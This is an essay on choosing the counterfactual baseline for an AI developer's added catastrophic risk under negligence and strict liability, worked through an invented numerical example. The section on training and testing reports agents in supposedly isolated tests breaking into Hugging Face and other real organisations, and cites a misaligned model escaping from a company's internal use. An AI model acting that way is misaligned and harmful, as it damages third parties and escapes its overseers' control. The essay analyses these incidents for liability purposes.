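# Choosing the Counterfactual Baseline for an AI Developer's Added Catastrophic Risk

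## What is a baseline, and why does added risk depend on it?

A counterfactual baseline is the imagined alternative against which someone measures what a person or company actually did. In debates about AI risk, the company is usually a developer of large general-purpose models, and the aim is to measure how much its conduct added to the chance of a catastrophe. This added risk, or increment, is the expected harm under the developer's actual conduct minus the expected harm under the baseline. The baseline could be that the developer kept the model off the market, released it with better safeguards, or ran it the way its competitors run theirs. Two people who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore report very different increments if they choose different baselines.

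AI companies and policy writers call a risk measured against a baseline "marginal risk", but they often don't state the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions. Whether 0.01% is the right figure depends partly on what else that actor could have used. If no comparable system exists, the baseline is what the actor could do with textbooks and the internet. If a competitor already sells a comparable system, the actor could have got much of the same help from it, so the release adds less risk. Leaving the baseline unstated does little harm in a general discussion, but it matters much more when a court or regulator wants to turn the increase into a sum of money.

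### Expected harm and the law of torts

Koessler and colleagues define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has an expected harm of $1,000. But expected harm doesn't distinguish a certain loss of $100 million, which a large company could pay for, from a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, which nobody could pay for. Both have an expected harm of $100 million. Regulators in other industries more often use several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value, at least for fatalities. An award of damages, however, has to be one number, which expected harm provides.

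The probability in this calculation is judged as of the time of the decision. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil takes this view in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where the estimate that counts is the one a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the model, given what the developer knew or should have known. Training or deploying a model may therefore have been a bad risk to take even if the model never hurt anyone.

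Tort law lets injured people sue those who injured them. Negligence, its most general ground of liability, covers harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff normally has to point to an untaken precaution, a specific step that the defendant should have taken but did not. In economic models of tort law, due care consists of every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. Strict liability covers harm from some activities and products, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals, however careful the defendant was. A careful defendant therefore pays for harm from the residual risk under strict liability but not under negligence.

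Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Weil and several other scholars want strict liability for at least some AI harms. Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes a developer bear all the costs of its activity when much of the benefit goes to others, which discourages useful releases as well as reckless ones. They disagree partly about whether a developer that has done everything reasonable should still pay for the remaining risk, which is a disagreement about baselines even if neither side describes it that way.

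On either ground the plaintiff must also prove causation, usually under the but-for test, by which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. In *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a critique of an influential summary of American tort law, Robertson (2009) explains how a court should apply the test to negligence. The court identifies the injury and the allegedly negligent conduct. It then imagines the same events with that conduct corrected just enough to be non-negligent, changes nothing else, and asks whether the plaintiff would probably have escaped the injury. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, for example, the court imagines the same driver on the same road at a safe speed, not that the driver had stayed home. If the car would have hit the pedestrian even at a safe speed, the speeding did not cause the injury, although the driving did.

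*Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000) makes the same point about a stream of accidents, using an example from the legal scholar Kahan. The owner of a sports stadium should have put up a 10-foot fence but put up a 9-foot one, and balls sometimes fly out and hurt people. The owner's carelessness accounts only for the balls that cross between 9 and 10 feet, since higher ones would have cleared a proper fence too. The stadium is therefore responsible for every ball if the baseline is an empty field, but only for the balls between 9 and 10 feet if the baseline is a stadium with the right fence.

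The but-for test is applied to an injury that has already happened, while an increment in expected harm measures how much a decision raised the chance of an injury. Ben-Shahar, following the economist Steven Shavell, calls these retrospective and prospective causation, and an old streetcar case shows that an act can be a cause in the first sense without being one in the second. A speeding streetcar arrived under a tree just as the tree fell. Had it gone slower, it would have been somewhere else, so the speeding passes the but-for test, but speeding does not raise the chance that a falling tree will hit a streetcar. A court that puts a price on a catastrophe that has not occurred has no injury to start from. It can still change one thing, hold the rest fixed and compare, as in the but-for test, but it has to compare probabilities.

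The reason to price such a risk is that ordinary damages, which compensate a plaintiff for an actual loss, fail for the largest harms. A harm is uninsurable if it is so large that no developer or insurer could pay the judgment, or that no court would be left to give one. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point a larger possible harm costs the company nothing more. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore proposes adding punitive damages to compensation in near misses, where a system does a harm small enough to compensate in a way that could have ended in an uninsurable one. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into joining it, and a hundred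 patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that chance was $2 billion, and each patient would collect $20 million in punitive damages. Courts do not do this today, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness and, as Weil says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, there is no precedent for basing them on risks that never materialised. He also concedes that the scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely to come before the catastrophe.

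The $2 billion in the clinical trial example is the risk of deploying the system, implicitly compared with a world in which nobody deployed it. Suppose the developer could have removed half of the 0.2% with a cheap monitoring tool, or the hospital would otherwise have bought a worse system from someone else. It is not obvious whether the bill should still be $2 billion in either case, and arithmetic alone cannot settle the question.

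### An invented example

Every later section uses the following example, whose numbers are invented. One developer deploys one model, which has a 10 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The model's expected harm is therefore $100 million, or $10 million for each 1 in 100,000 of probability. The catastrophe would be uninsurable, and it has not happened.

The developer could have taken three precautions but took none. Precaution A, say a filter on dangerous requests, would have cost $10 million and lowered the risk by 4 in 100,000, preventing $40 million of expected harm. Precaution B, say stricter checks on who gets access, would have cost $20 million and lowered the risk by 3 in 100,000, preventing $30 million. Both would have prevented more expected harm than they cost. Precaution C, say a long delay for further testing, would have cost $50 million and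 lowered the risk by only 1 in 100,000, preventing $10 million, which is less than it cost.

Due care therefore consists of A and B without C. Adding the developer's spending on precautions to the expected harm that remains gives the same result. With no precautions, the total is $100 million. A alone lowers it to $70 million, and A and B together lower it to $60 million ($30 million of precautions and $30 million of remaining harm). Adding C raises it back to $100 million. So due care leaves a risk of 3 in 100,000. Taking all three precautions would still leave 2 in 100,000, and the only way to bring the risk from this model to zero is not to deploy it. Under current law, as Weil summarizes it in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, declining to build or deploy a system does not count as a reasonable precaution that a plaintiff can accuse a developer of omitting.

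The developer also has rivals, which take some care but less than due care. If the developer had handled its model the way a typical rival handles one, the chance of catastrophe would have been 8 in 100,000. If it had stayed out of the market, three quarters of the use of its model would have moved to such rivals, a shift called "displacement", and the other quarter would not have happened. The developer's absence would therefore have raised the chance of catastrophe from rivals' models by 6 in 100,000 (three quarters of 8).

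Displacement on this scale is plausible. Ramakrishnan cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that other companies would soon have models as capable at hacking as Anthropic's newest one, and that openly available Chinese models would follow within a year and a half.

| Baseline | Chance of catastrophe under the baseline (per 100,000) | Increment in chance (per 100,000) | Increment in expected harm |
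|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment, rivals ignored | 0 | 10 | $100M |
| No deployment, rivals counted | 6 | 4 | $40M |
| Due care | 3 | 7 | $70M |
| Industry practice | 8 | 2 | $20M |

The developer's actual conduct carries the same chance of catastrophe in every row, 10 in 100,000, but the added risk differs by up to a factor of five depending on the baseline. If damages were proportional to added risk, they would differ by the same factor.

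For simplicity, the example assumes that risk rises in proportion to use, that the effects of the precautions can be added together, and that the risk the rivals already posed is the same in every row and so cancels out. The figures for due care and industry practice also assume that the developer keeps its users when it becomes more careful.

Once the calculation includes rivals, not deploying gives a smaller increment than due care, even though it sounds like the most demanding standard. Staying out leaves a risk of 6 in 100,000, because the users go to rivals who are also careless, while a careful deployment leaves 3 in 100,000. The order depends on how many users would move. If less than three eighths of the use went to rivals, staying out would leave a risk below 3 in 100,000 and would again give the larger increment.

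### Cause, fault and difference to total risk

People who argue about an AI developer's added risk are often answering different questions. One question is what the developer caused. The natural way to answer it is to compare against a world without the developer's model and count only harm that comes through that model, which excludes a catastrophe at a rival. In the example, the answer is $100 million, and strict liability comes closest to charging the developer that amount.

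What the developer did wrong is a narrower matter. It was free to deploy, on the assumptions of negligence law, but it should have taken A and B. The expected harm from that failure is $70 million, and the other $30 million comes from a deployment that would have been lawful. (The $70 million supposes that the plaintiff complains of both omissions; a plaintiff who alleges only one of them gets a smaller figure.)

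A regulator, or a developer deciding whether to enter the market, might want to know how much the developer changes total risk. That calculation has to include the rivals, and the answer is $40 million.

The three can even differ in sign. In the table below, the model and rivals stay the same, and only the developer's level of care varies.

| Developer's conduct | What it caused | What it did wrong | Difference to total risk |
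|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | $100M | $70M | $40M more |
| Industry practice | $80M | $50M | $20M more |
| Due care | $30M | $0 | $30M less |

A developer that takes due care causes $30 million of expected harm, does nothing wrong, and makes the world safer by $30 million. These statements are consistent because they address different questions. A developer that defends a careless release by saying that someone else would have released something similar is addressing how much difference it made, not what it did wrong. A critic who replies that the developer must answer for the full $100 million is addressing the total expected harm it caused.

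The difference a developer makes to total risk can also be larger than what it caused. In the example, rivals only absorb users, but a release may also push them to hurry. Weil describes a chain in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and move closer to the frontier, OpenAI speeds up and takes less care in response, and an OpenAI system then does harm. He thinks it "just not plausible" to hold Meta liable for that harm. If the chain is real, Meta's release added more to total risk than any court would say it caused.

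The comparison with industry practice, which gave $20 million, does not generally fit any of these questions. It would measure what the developer did wrong if typical rivals took due care, but in the example they leave a risk of 8 in 100,000, while due care would leave 3 in 100,000. A developer that copied them exactly would have an increment of zero on this baseline, even though it carelessly left $50 million of expected harm that due care would have prevented. The comparison would measure the developer's effect on total risk only if every user moved to a rival, because the rivals' 8 in 100,000 would then fully replace the developer's 10 in 100,000.

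## What does a no-deployment baseline charge a developer for?

A no-deployment baseline counts every catastrophe the developer's model might cause as added risk, including those that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A court applying strict liability makes roughly this comparison. If rubble from a blasting site hits a passer-by, the court asks whether the blasting caused the injury, not whether it could have been done more carefully. It therefore compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had blasted there.

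In the invented example, this baseline charges a developer that takes no precautions $100 million, and one that takes due care the $30 million of residual risk. (These sums suppose that courts can collect the money somehow, for instance through the punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses.)

### Care and the level of activity

The usual economic reason for charging someone who took due care comes from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it, their level of activity. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care pays nothing if she hits a pedestrian. She therefore considers only what a trip is worth to her when deciding whether to drive, and she drives too much because she ignores the risk that each extra mile poses to pedestrians. Under strict liability, she pays for accidents however careful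 she was, so she takes only the trips that are worth more to her than the harm she can expect to cause.

Let *x* be the level of care, *y* the amount of activity, *a(x, y)* what the activity is worth to the injurer after she pays for care, and *l(x)* the expected harm from each unit of activity. If victims can't reduce the risk, society does best when *a(x, y) − y·l(x)* is as large as possible. An injurer under strict liability pays *y·l(x)* in damages, so she maximises the same quantity. Under negligence, she takes due care, *x\**, pays no damages, and maximises *a(x\*, y)* alone. She therefore increases her activity until one more unit is worth nothing to her, although society would do best if she stopped when one more unit was worth *l(x\*)*.

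For an AI developer, the amount of activity includes how widely it sells access. Suppose the developer in the example sells access in ten equal blocks, each with $3 million of residual risk, and the last block, perhaps a heavily discounted service, earns it $2 million. Under negligence, the developer sells that block because it doesn't pay for the residual risk. Under strict liability it would have to pay, so it drops the block, which leaves society $1 million better off. Shavell similarly argues that if taxi drivers don't pay for accidents that happen despite careful driving, fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many taxis.

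Strict liability doesn't push the developer beyond due care. Precaution C would cost $50 million and save it $10 million in expected damages, so it would rather pay the damages. In theory, both rules lead it to take A and B and skip C, but in practice strict liability can also improve care, because courts can't observe everything. Shavell (2018) gives the example of drivers who text at the wheel because they expect nobody could prove it. The 1980 article applies the argument to anything courts leave out of the standard of care, such as a firm's spending on research into safer technology. Weil thinks this matters especially for AI, where nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A developer that will pay for the residual risk has a reason to look for ways to reduce it that aren't yet standard practice.

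Courts could avoid the problem by treating excessive activity as carelessness. Shavell thinks they mostly don't because they would have to decide how much a person should drive or an industry should produce. Strict liability leaves that decision to the person who knows what the activity is worth.

### A release worth $45 million

Suppose releasing the model is worth $45 million to the developer before it pays for precautions or damages. Under negligence, a careful release costs $30 million in precautions, so the developer gains $15 million and releases the model. Under strict liability, it also pays $30 million in expected damages, so it would expect to lose $15 million and doesn't release. In general, the developer releases the model if doing so is worth more than $30 million to it under negligence, or $60 million under strict liability.

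If the developer captures the full social value of the release, strict liability leads to the right decision. The release brings society $45 million in benefits but costs $60 million in precautions and expected harm, so society is better off without it.

But developers rarely capture all the value of what they release. Ramakrishnan mentions Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers. If software makers fix those flaws, everyone who uses the software is safer, and most of them pay Anthropic nothing. The table shows how benefits to other people change the result.

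| Worth to the developer | Worth to others | Net gain to society from a careful release | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45M | $0 | −$15M | Releases | Stays out |
| $45M | $40M | +$25M | Releases | Stays out |
| $70M | $0 | +$10M | Releases | Releases |
| $20M | $50M | +$10M | Stays out | Stays out |

In the second row, strict liability stops a release that would have made society $25 million better off. Negligence leads to the right decision there, but only because the developer makes two offsetting errors, ignoring $30 million of residual harm to other people and $40 million of benefit to them. The errors would cancel exactly if the harm and the benefit were equal. In the first row there is no outside benefit, and negligence allows a harmful release. In the last row the outside benefit is so large that even a developer with no liability for residual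 risk does too little.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because of losses like the one in the second row, especially losses of a model's most powerful functions, including tools that help people defend themselves. Weil replies that benefits to others are a reason for subsidies, and that excusing a developer from liability for part of its risk is a badly targeted subsidy. He is right on the numbers in the table. If a government paid the developer the release's value to others and also held it strictly liable, the developer would make the best choice in all four rows. A negligence rule amounts to a flat $30 million subsidy for any careful release, whether or not anyone else benefits.

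The difficulty is that somebody has to pay the accurate subsidy. Weil notes that Congress has put billions of dollars into supporting beneficial innovation, but that doesn't show that a particular developer gets money when its model makes other people's software safer. If it gets nothing, both available rules are imperfect, and strict liability does better only if the harm it prevents exceeds the outside benefits it suppresses. Weil agrees that this is the right comparison. He expects developers to find ways to cut risk without giving up much of the benefit, in which case strict liability would suppress little.

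The calculation also depends on keeping harm that would have happened anyway in the comparison world. Ben-Shahar warns that strict liability can crush a worthwhile activity if the defendant pays for losses that would have happened without it, as when a car manufacturer pays for accidents that bad roads made unavoidable. Suppose that, after due care, there is a 3 in 100,000 chance that an attacker uses the model in a catastrophe, but in two of those three chances the attacker would have succeeded without any AI model. Only $10 million of expected harm is then due to the release. A developer that values release at $45 million would pay that and go ahead, and it should. If the court charged it the full $30 million, it would stay out. (The attacker might instead have used a rival's model, which raises separate questions about displacement.)

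### Weil's objection to the Hand formula

The economic definition of due care goes back to Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden, *B*, was less than *P × L*, where *L* is the size of the possible injury and *P* is how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of that injury.

Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that the Hand formula fails on its own economic terms even if courts apply it perfectly. Once the defendant has taken every worthwhile precaution, other people bear the remaining risk without compensation. Weil contrasts the formula with a carbon tax, under which a factory pays for each ton it emits even after installing all the pollution controls worth installing. Under a Hand formula for carbon, the factory would pay nothing after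 that point, and nobody would have checked whether its output was worth the remaining emissions. He thinks a direct tax on risky conduct would be impractical for most accidents, and that strict liability is a decent approximation of one.

Weil makes a less familiar point about what he calls the mode of an activity. Someone crossing town can cycle, drive a small car or drive a large SUV, and the choice affects how badly an accident will hurt a pedestrian. Courts rarely treat driving an SUV as negligent in itself. They could demand more care from SUV drivers, but Weil shows that this may not be enough. In one of his calculations, each extra dollar spent on precautions reduces the risk by less than the one before. An activity just dangerous enough to require $100 of precautions leaves $241 of residual risk, while one dangerous enough to require $1,000 leaves $2,049. Someone who switches to the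 more dangerous activity therefore spends $900 more on precautions and imposes about $1,800 more in uncompensated risk on others. The result depends on how quickly precautions reduce risk. If each $100 removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, both activities can leave the same residual risk.

AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or run it on their own servers. As Ramakrishnan explains, a developer that publishes the weights can no longer watch for misuse or correct flaws it discovers later. Publication also has benefits, especially for outside researchers who need to inspect the weights, so a court might reasonably hesitate to call it careless. Under negligence, the developer could then publish without paying for the extra risk, while under strict liability it would have to decide whether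 its own benefit from publishing was worth that risk.

Weil also argues that small mistakes by courts matter more than they seem to. A self-interested firm will adopt a $900 precaution that prevents $1,000 of expected harm only if it thinks a court is more than 90% likely to hold it liable for skipping the precaution. For precautions B and A in the example, that threshold is two thirds and one quarter respectively if damages equal the expected harm that an omission causes. It is lower for A because A is much better value. Under strict liability the plaintiff doesn't have to prove what the developer should have done, so this source of error goes away, although proving that the model caused the harm may still be hard.

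These arguments are strongest where the victims are strangers. Customers who understand a risk can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price, so Weil would keep negligence for most harm to customers. Victims can also affect how often accidents happen. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the victim's losses and both sides' care can give injurers and strangers the right incentives at once, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice then depends on whose activity it is more important to control. He uses this to explain why the law applies strict liability to wild animals and unusually hazardous activities. Those activities stand out, while the people they hurt are going about their ordinary lives, as the victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would be.

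### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

American courts apply strict liability to only some risky activities. Under the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it isn't in common usage and if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The size of this residual risk therefore affects both whether strict liability applies and how much it adds to what a defendant owes.

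Weil thinks training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Whether the risk stays highly significant despite reasonable care is more controversial. He believes it does, but he doesn't expect courts to agree if they apply existing doctrine mechanically, and he admits that treating any software project this way would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

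In the example, the residual risk is 3 in 100,000. Whether that is highly significant depends on how much weight a court gives to the $1 trillion. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case that Weil discusses, a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman standing outside her home. Lord Reid said that a court should consider both the chance of an injury and how serious it would be, but not how hard it would have been to prevent. In his view, nobody should play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. He still found for the defendant, because the chance was extremely small. A judge who focused on the chance might likewise find for the AI developer. But a cricket ball can't kill a million people, so a plaintiff could argue that the seriousness of the harm should count for more here.

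Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the law should stop requiring an activity to be uncommon before strict liability applies. His earlier reasoning supports this, since his main example of an activity people do too much was driving, a common activity. The requirement may not matter much for AI while only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, but it could if training becomes cheap.

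The practical case for strict liability is that standard safety practices may not be good enough. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the usual tests and safety training, but someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run an enormous internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable in negligence, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The responsible course might have been to wait until better safeguards existed. Strict liability gives a developer a financial reason to wait, which it lacks if it expects a court to examine only its safeguards.

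### The cost of insurance

Shavell's model leaves out the costs of running the legal system and spreading risk. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that these costs could reverse the case for strict liability. Geistfeld is a law professor at New York University and the principal drafter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his view may carry some weight with courts.

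Geistfeld starts with a common argument for strict liability. AI systems are so opaque that plaintiffs will often be unable to prove negligence, so a business that pays only for proven negligence may take too little care. He accepts that strict liability might then reduce injuries, but points out that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If the business also buys liability insurance for the same injuries, it passes the cost on in its prices, and people pay for two sets of insurance. Negligence liability has this problem too, but strict liability covers many more injuries and so duplicates more insurance. If strict liability prevented $5 million of injuries but raised the total cost of insurance by $8 million, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off.

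Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, uses the way insurance works to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Health and disability insurers don't raise customers' premiums for using risky AI products, so customers have little reason to avoid those products. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI systems, through a no-fault scheme modelled on workers' compensation. One of his conditions is that the residual risk must be insurable, meaning that different people's losses are independent of each other. He therefore rejects the scheme for financial advice, where a market crash could hurt every client at once.

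Geistfeld's objection is serious for ordinary injuries, and choosing between him and Logue would require figures on how much duplicated insurance costs and how many injuries strict liability prevents. The objection is much weaker against charging for catastrophic risk. People's own insurance could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so the developer's insurance would duplicate little useful cover. Logue's scheme doesn't fit either, because a catastrophe would produce an enormous number of claims at once.

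A developer might be able to insure against the many small harms for which Geistfeld thinks strict liability is wasteful, but not against the rare disaster for which Weil most wants to charge it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated. They expect AI insurance to grow like cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, but the catastrophe in the example would cost about sixty times that. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers can't currently cover extreme AI catastrophes, because they have no stable record of past losses to set prices from and because one event could exceed any single insurer's capital.

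### Training, testing, internal use and release

"No deployment" usually means that the public never got the model. But a developer also trains the model, tests it and often uses it internally, and any of these activities can cause harm. The baseline depends on which of them the comparison world leaves out.

Events in 2026 made this a practical question. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI described in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the test involved about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them an internal model, had breached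 three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but the harm came from testing. If the baseline removes only the public release, the same tests and break-ins still happen, so the developer's added risk from them is zero. To count them against the developer, a court has to remove the tests from the baseline, or go back further and remove the training.

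Ramakrishnan treats internal deployment as a separate source of risk. Developers use their most powerful models to speed up their own research and to monitor other models. He cites what he calls the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a company that was using it internally. Products liability, the law of defective goods, would probably not cover such a case, because the company hasn't sold or distributed anything. Negligence law would cover it, as well as a developer's failure to protect a model from theft. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities could also apply to these cases if courts defined the activity as training and using frontier models. Weil's proposal names both training and deployment.

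The definition affects which projects go ahead. Suppose that, even with due care, the model in the example also had a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe before release, for an expected harm of $20 million. The residual risk of the whole project is then $50 million, $30 million of it from after release. Suppose too that the project is worth $70 million to the developer after the cost of training, all of it from the release, and that precautions still cost $30 million. If the developer pays only for risk from the release, it expects to gain $10 million and trains the model. If it pays for the whole project's risk, it expects to lose $10 million and doesn't train the model.

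Once the model exists and testing is over, the $20 million no longer affects whether the developer should release it, because that risk has already been taken. The decision to release should be compared with keeping the finished model private, and the decision to train with never building it. A charge that begins at release doesn't cover the decision to train. It also doesn't cover internal use, so a developer could avoid the charge by keeping a dangerous model for its own research.

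Testing is harder to account for because it creates some risk in order to reduce a later one. If the extra tests in precaution C had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, that risk would cancel the reduction they bring, and the delay would not lower the total risk. A court that asks what would have happened without a test has to decide whether the developer would have released the model untested or not released it at all. If the developer would have released it untested, a test that did some damage may still have lowered the total risk.

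## Which increment does negligence law pick out?

In a negligence case, the court compares what the developer did with the same conduct plus a precaution the plaintiff says it omitted. The comparison world still includes the deployment and any carelessness the plaintiff didn't complain about. In the invented example, the increment for the same careless release can therefore be $30 million, $40 million or $70 million, depending on which omissions the plaintiff pleads and proves.

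This account of negligence comes mainly from Mark Grady, a law professor at UCLA, who developed it in articles published in 1983 and 1989. According to the 1989 article, which Fennell (2018) quotes in *Accidents and Aggregates*, courts consider the precautions that the plaintiff says the defendant omitted, and ask whether any of them, added to those already in place, would have reduced accidents by more than it cost. On this view, a court doesn't need to know how an ideally careful defendant would have behaved.

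### From the omitted step to the harm

The plaintiff names a precaution the defendant didn't take, and shows that it was reasonable to require it and that it would have prevented the harm. According to Grady's *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002), the same untaken precaution must be both the breach of duty and the but-for cause of the injury, and its link to the injury must be more than a coincidence. The link is only a coincidence if, for example, a streetcar's speeding happens to put it under a tree just as the tree falls.

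Suppose an attacker uses the model in the example to do a small, compensable harm. He signed up under a false name, which stricter access checks (precaution B) would have caught. He also worded his requests so innocently that a filter (precaution A) would have let them through. The developer was careless in omitting both precautions, but the plaintiff can win only on the failure to take B, because A would not have stopped this attacker. If the court then priced only the catastrophic risk from that proven breach, it would arrive at $30 million and leave out the $40 million from the missing filter, even though omitting the filter was the worse mistake.

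*United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, the case behind the Hand formula, also shows why the choice of step matters so much. The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank with a cargo of flour. According to the opinion, which the casebook chapter *Breach of Duty* reprints, two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat. But the man who looked after the barge, the bargee, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. Better knots would have prevented both the collision and the sinking, while a bargee on board could have prevented the sinking even if he could do nothing about the collision.

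Plaintiffs usually lose if they can't name a precaution the defendant should have taken. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady 2019) cites a case in which something cut a boy in a Home Depot store while his sister rocked him on a roll of carpet. His parents couldn't say what had cut him or what the store could have done about it, and the court ruled for the store without a trial. People hurt by an AI model could have the same trouble if they claim only that the developer should have made its model safe, instead of naming a precaution whose cost and effect a court could examine, such as filtering requests about pathogens.

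The plaintiff then needs evidence that the filter would have worked. Grady's *Causation and Foreseeability* (2013) explains that in a speeding case, a 90-foot skid mark may show that a slower driver would have stopped in time. In an AI case, logs could provide this evidence, since an expert could run the attacker's requests through the kind of filter the developer should have had.

As an exception, a plaintiff can proceed without naming a precaution when the accident itself suggests carelessness, as when a barrel falls from a warehouse onto a pedestrian. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*. With no named precaution to set the baseline, the natural comparison is with due care as a whole, which gives $70 million in the example.

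### The Hand formula at the margin

Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists three main factors for judging whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of reducing the risk. These correspond to *P*, *L* and *B* in the Hand formula.

Grady points out that Judge Hand applied the formula by comparing the burden of one particular step with the risk that this step would have removed, while conceding that Hand's wording seems to refer to the total risk. In the example, precaution C costs $50 million and would prevent only $10 million of the model's $100 million total expected harm. C therefore fails the test as Hand applied it, although it would pass if *P* meant the whole chance of an accident.

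Let *s* be the precautions the developer took, and *s′* the same precautions plus the pleaded step. If *c* is the cost of precautions and *p* the chance of a catastrophe, the omission is negligent when

*c(s′) − c(s) < [p(s) − p(s′)] × L*

The right-hand side is the increment, measured against a baseline in which the developer takes the added step. So the court needs the same figure to decide whether the developer was negligent and how much risk its negligence added.

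| Pleaded step | Cost | Chance of catastrophe with the step (per 100,000) | Increment | Negligent to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (filter) | $10M | 6 | $40M | Yes |
| B (access checks) | $20M | 7 | $30M | Yes |
| C (long delay) | $50M | 9 | $10M | No |
| A and B | $30M | 3 | $70M | Yes |

If the plaintiff pleads only A, the developer in the comparison world has a filter but still doesn't check who its users are. That developer is still negligent and leaves a risk of 6 in 100,000, twice what due care would leave. Robertson's version of the but-for test, which corrects the defendant's conduct just enough to make it non-negligent, gives the same answer only if the plaintiff pleads both omissions. Even then, the claim leaves out the $30 million of residual risk that strict liability would add.

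The numbers on the right-hand side must be ones the developer could have known. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co.*, an 1856 English case that Grady discusses, ice jammed the plugs of a new fire hydrant system during an unprecedented cold spell, and a burst pipe flooded a house. Cleaning the plugs would have cost almost nothing, but the company won because its employees had no practical way of knowing that cleaning them would help. A developer might make the same defence if its model had an ability that nobody had reason to expect, but not if its own tests had already found that ability.

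The left-hand side includes the harm a precaution would cause, as well as the money spent on it. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.*, a power line fell on a telephone wire in a storm, and a woman on the telephone suffered trauma from the noise. She argued that the company should have insulated the power lines or hung mesh baskets under them. The court rejected both precautions because either would have made a broken line more likely to stay live and electrocute someone in the street. An AI filter can also cause harm. If it refuses questions about hacking, it also refuses some from people who are trying to defend their systems. If those refusals cost the defenders $35 million, the filter's total burden would rise to $45 million, more than the $40 million of harm it prevents, and omitting it would no longer be negligent.

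Courts also count the cost of a precaution everywhere the defendant would have had to take it. In *Adams v. Bullock*, a boy swinging an eight-foot wire on a bridge touched a trolley wire below and was burned. A guard at that spot might have been cheap, but the accident could have happened anywhere on the line, so Judge Cardozo considered what it would take to guard the whole system. Similarly, an AI developer has to choose a filter for all requests. The burden of blocking the request that led to a disaster therefore includes all the filter's wrong refusals, even if it may seem in hindsight that blocking that request alone would have had no downside. Fennell makes this point about machines in general, noting that an owner can't have a supervisor appear only when the machine fails.

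Juries don't normally hear this arithmetic. *Carroll Towing* was an admiralty case, which judges decide alone. In ordinary American negligence cases, as Grady describes them, the judge tells jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and uses cost-benefit analysis mainly to stop them from demanding too much. Jurors are largely free to forgive a defendant who omitted a worthwhile step. A judge would therefore throw out a claim based on C, while a jury could find for the developer even on A. Jurors have less freedom to forgive deliberate gross negligence, which could matter if a developer's records show that it considered and rejected a cheap filter. The table gives the increments that successful claims would pick out, but a plaintiff can't count on succeeding.

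### Due care and the cost-justified step

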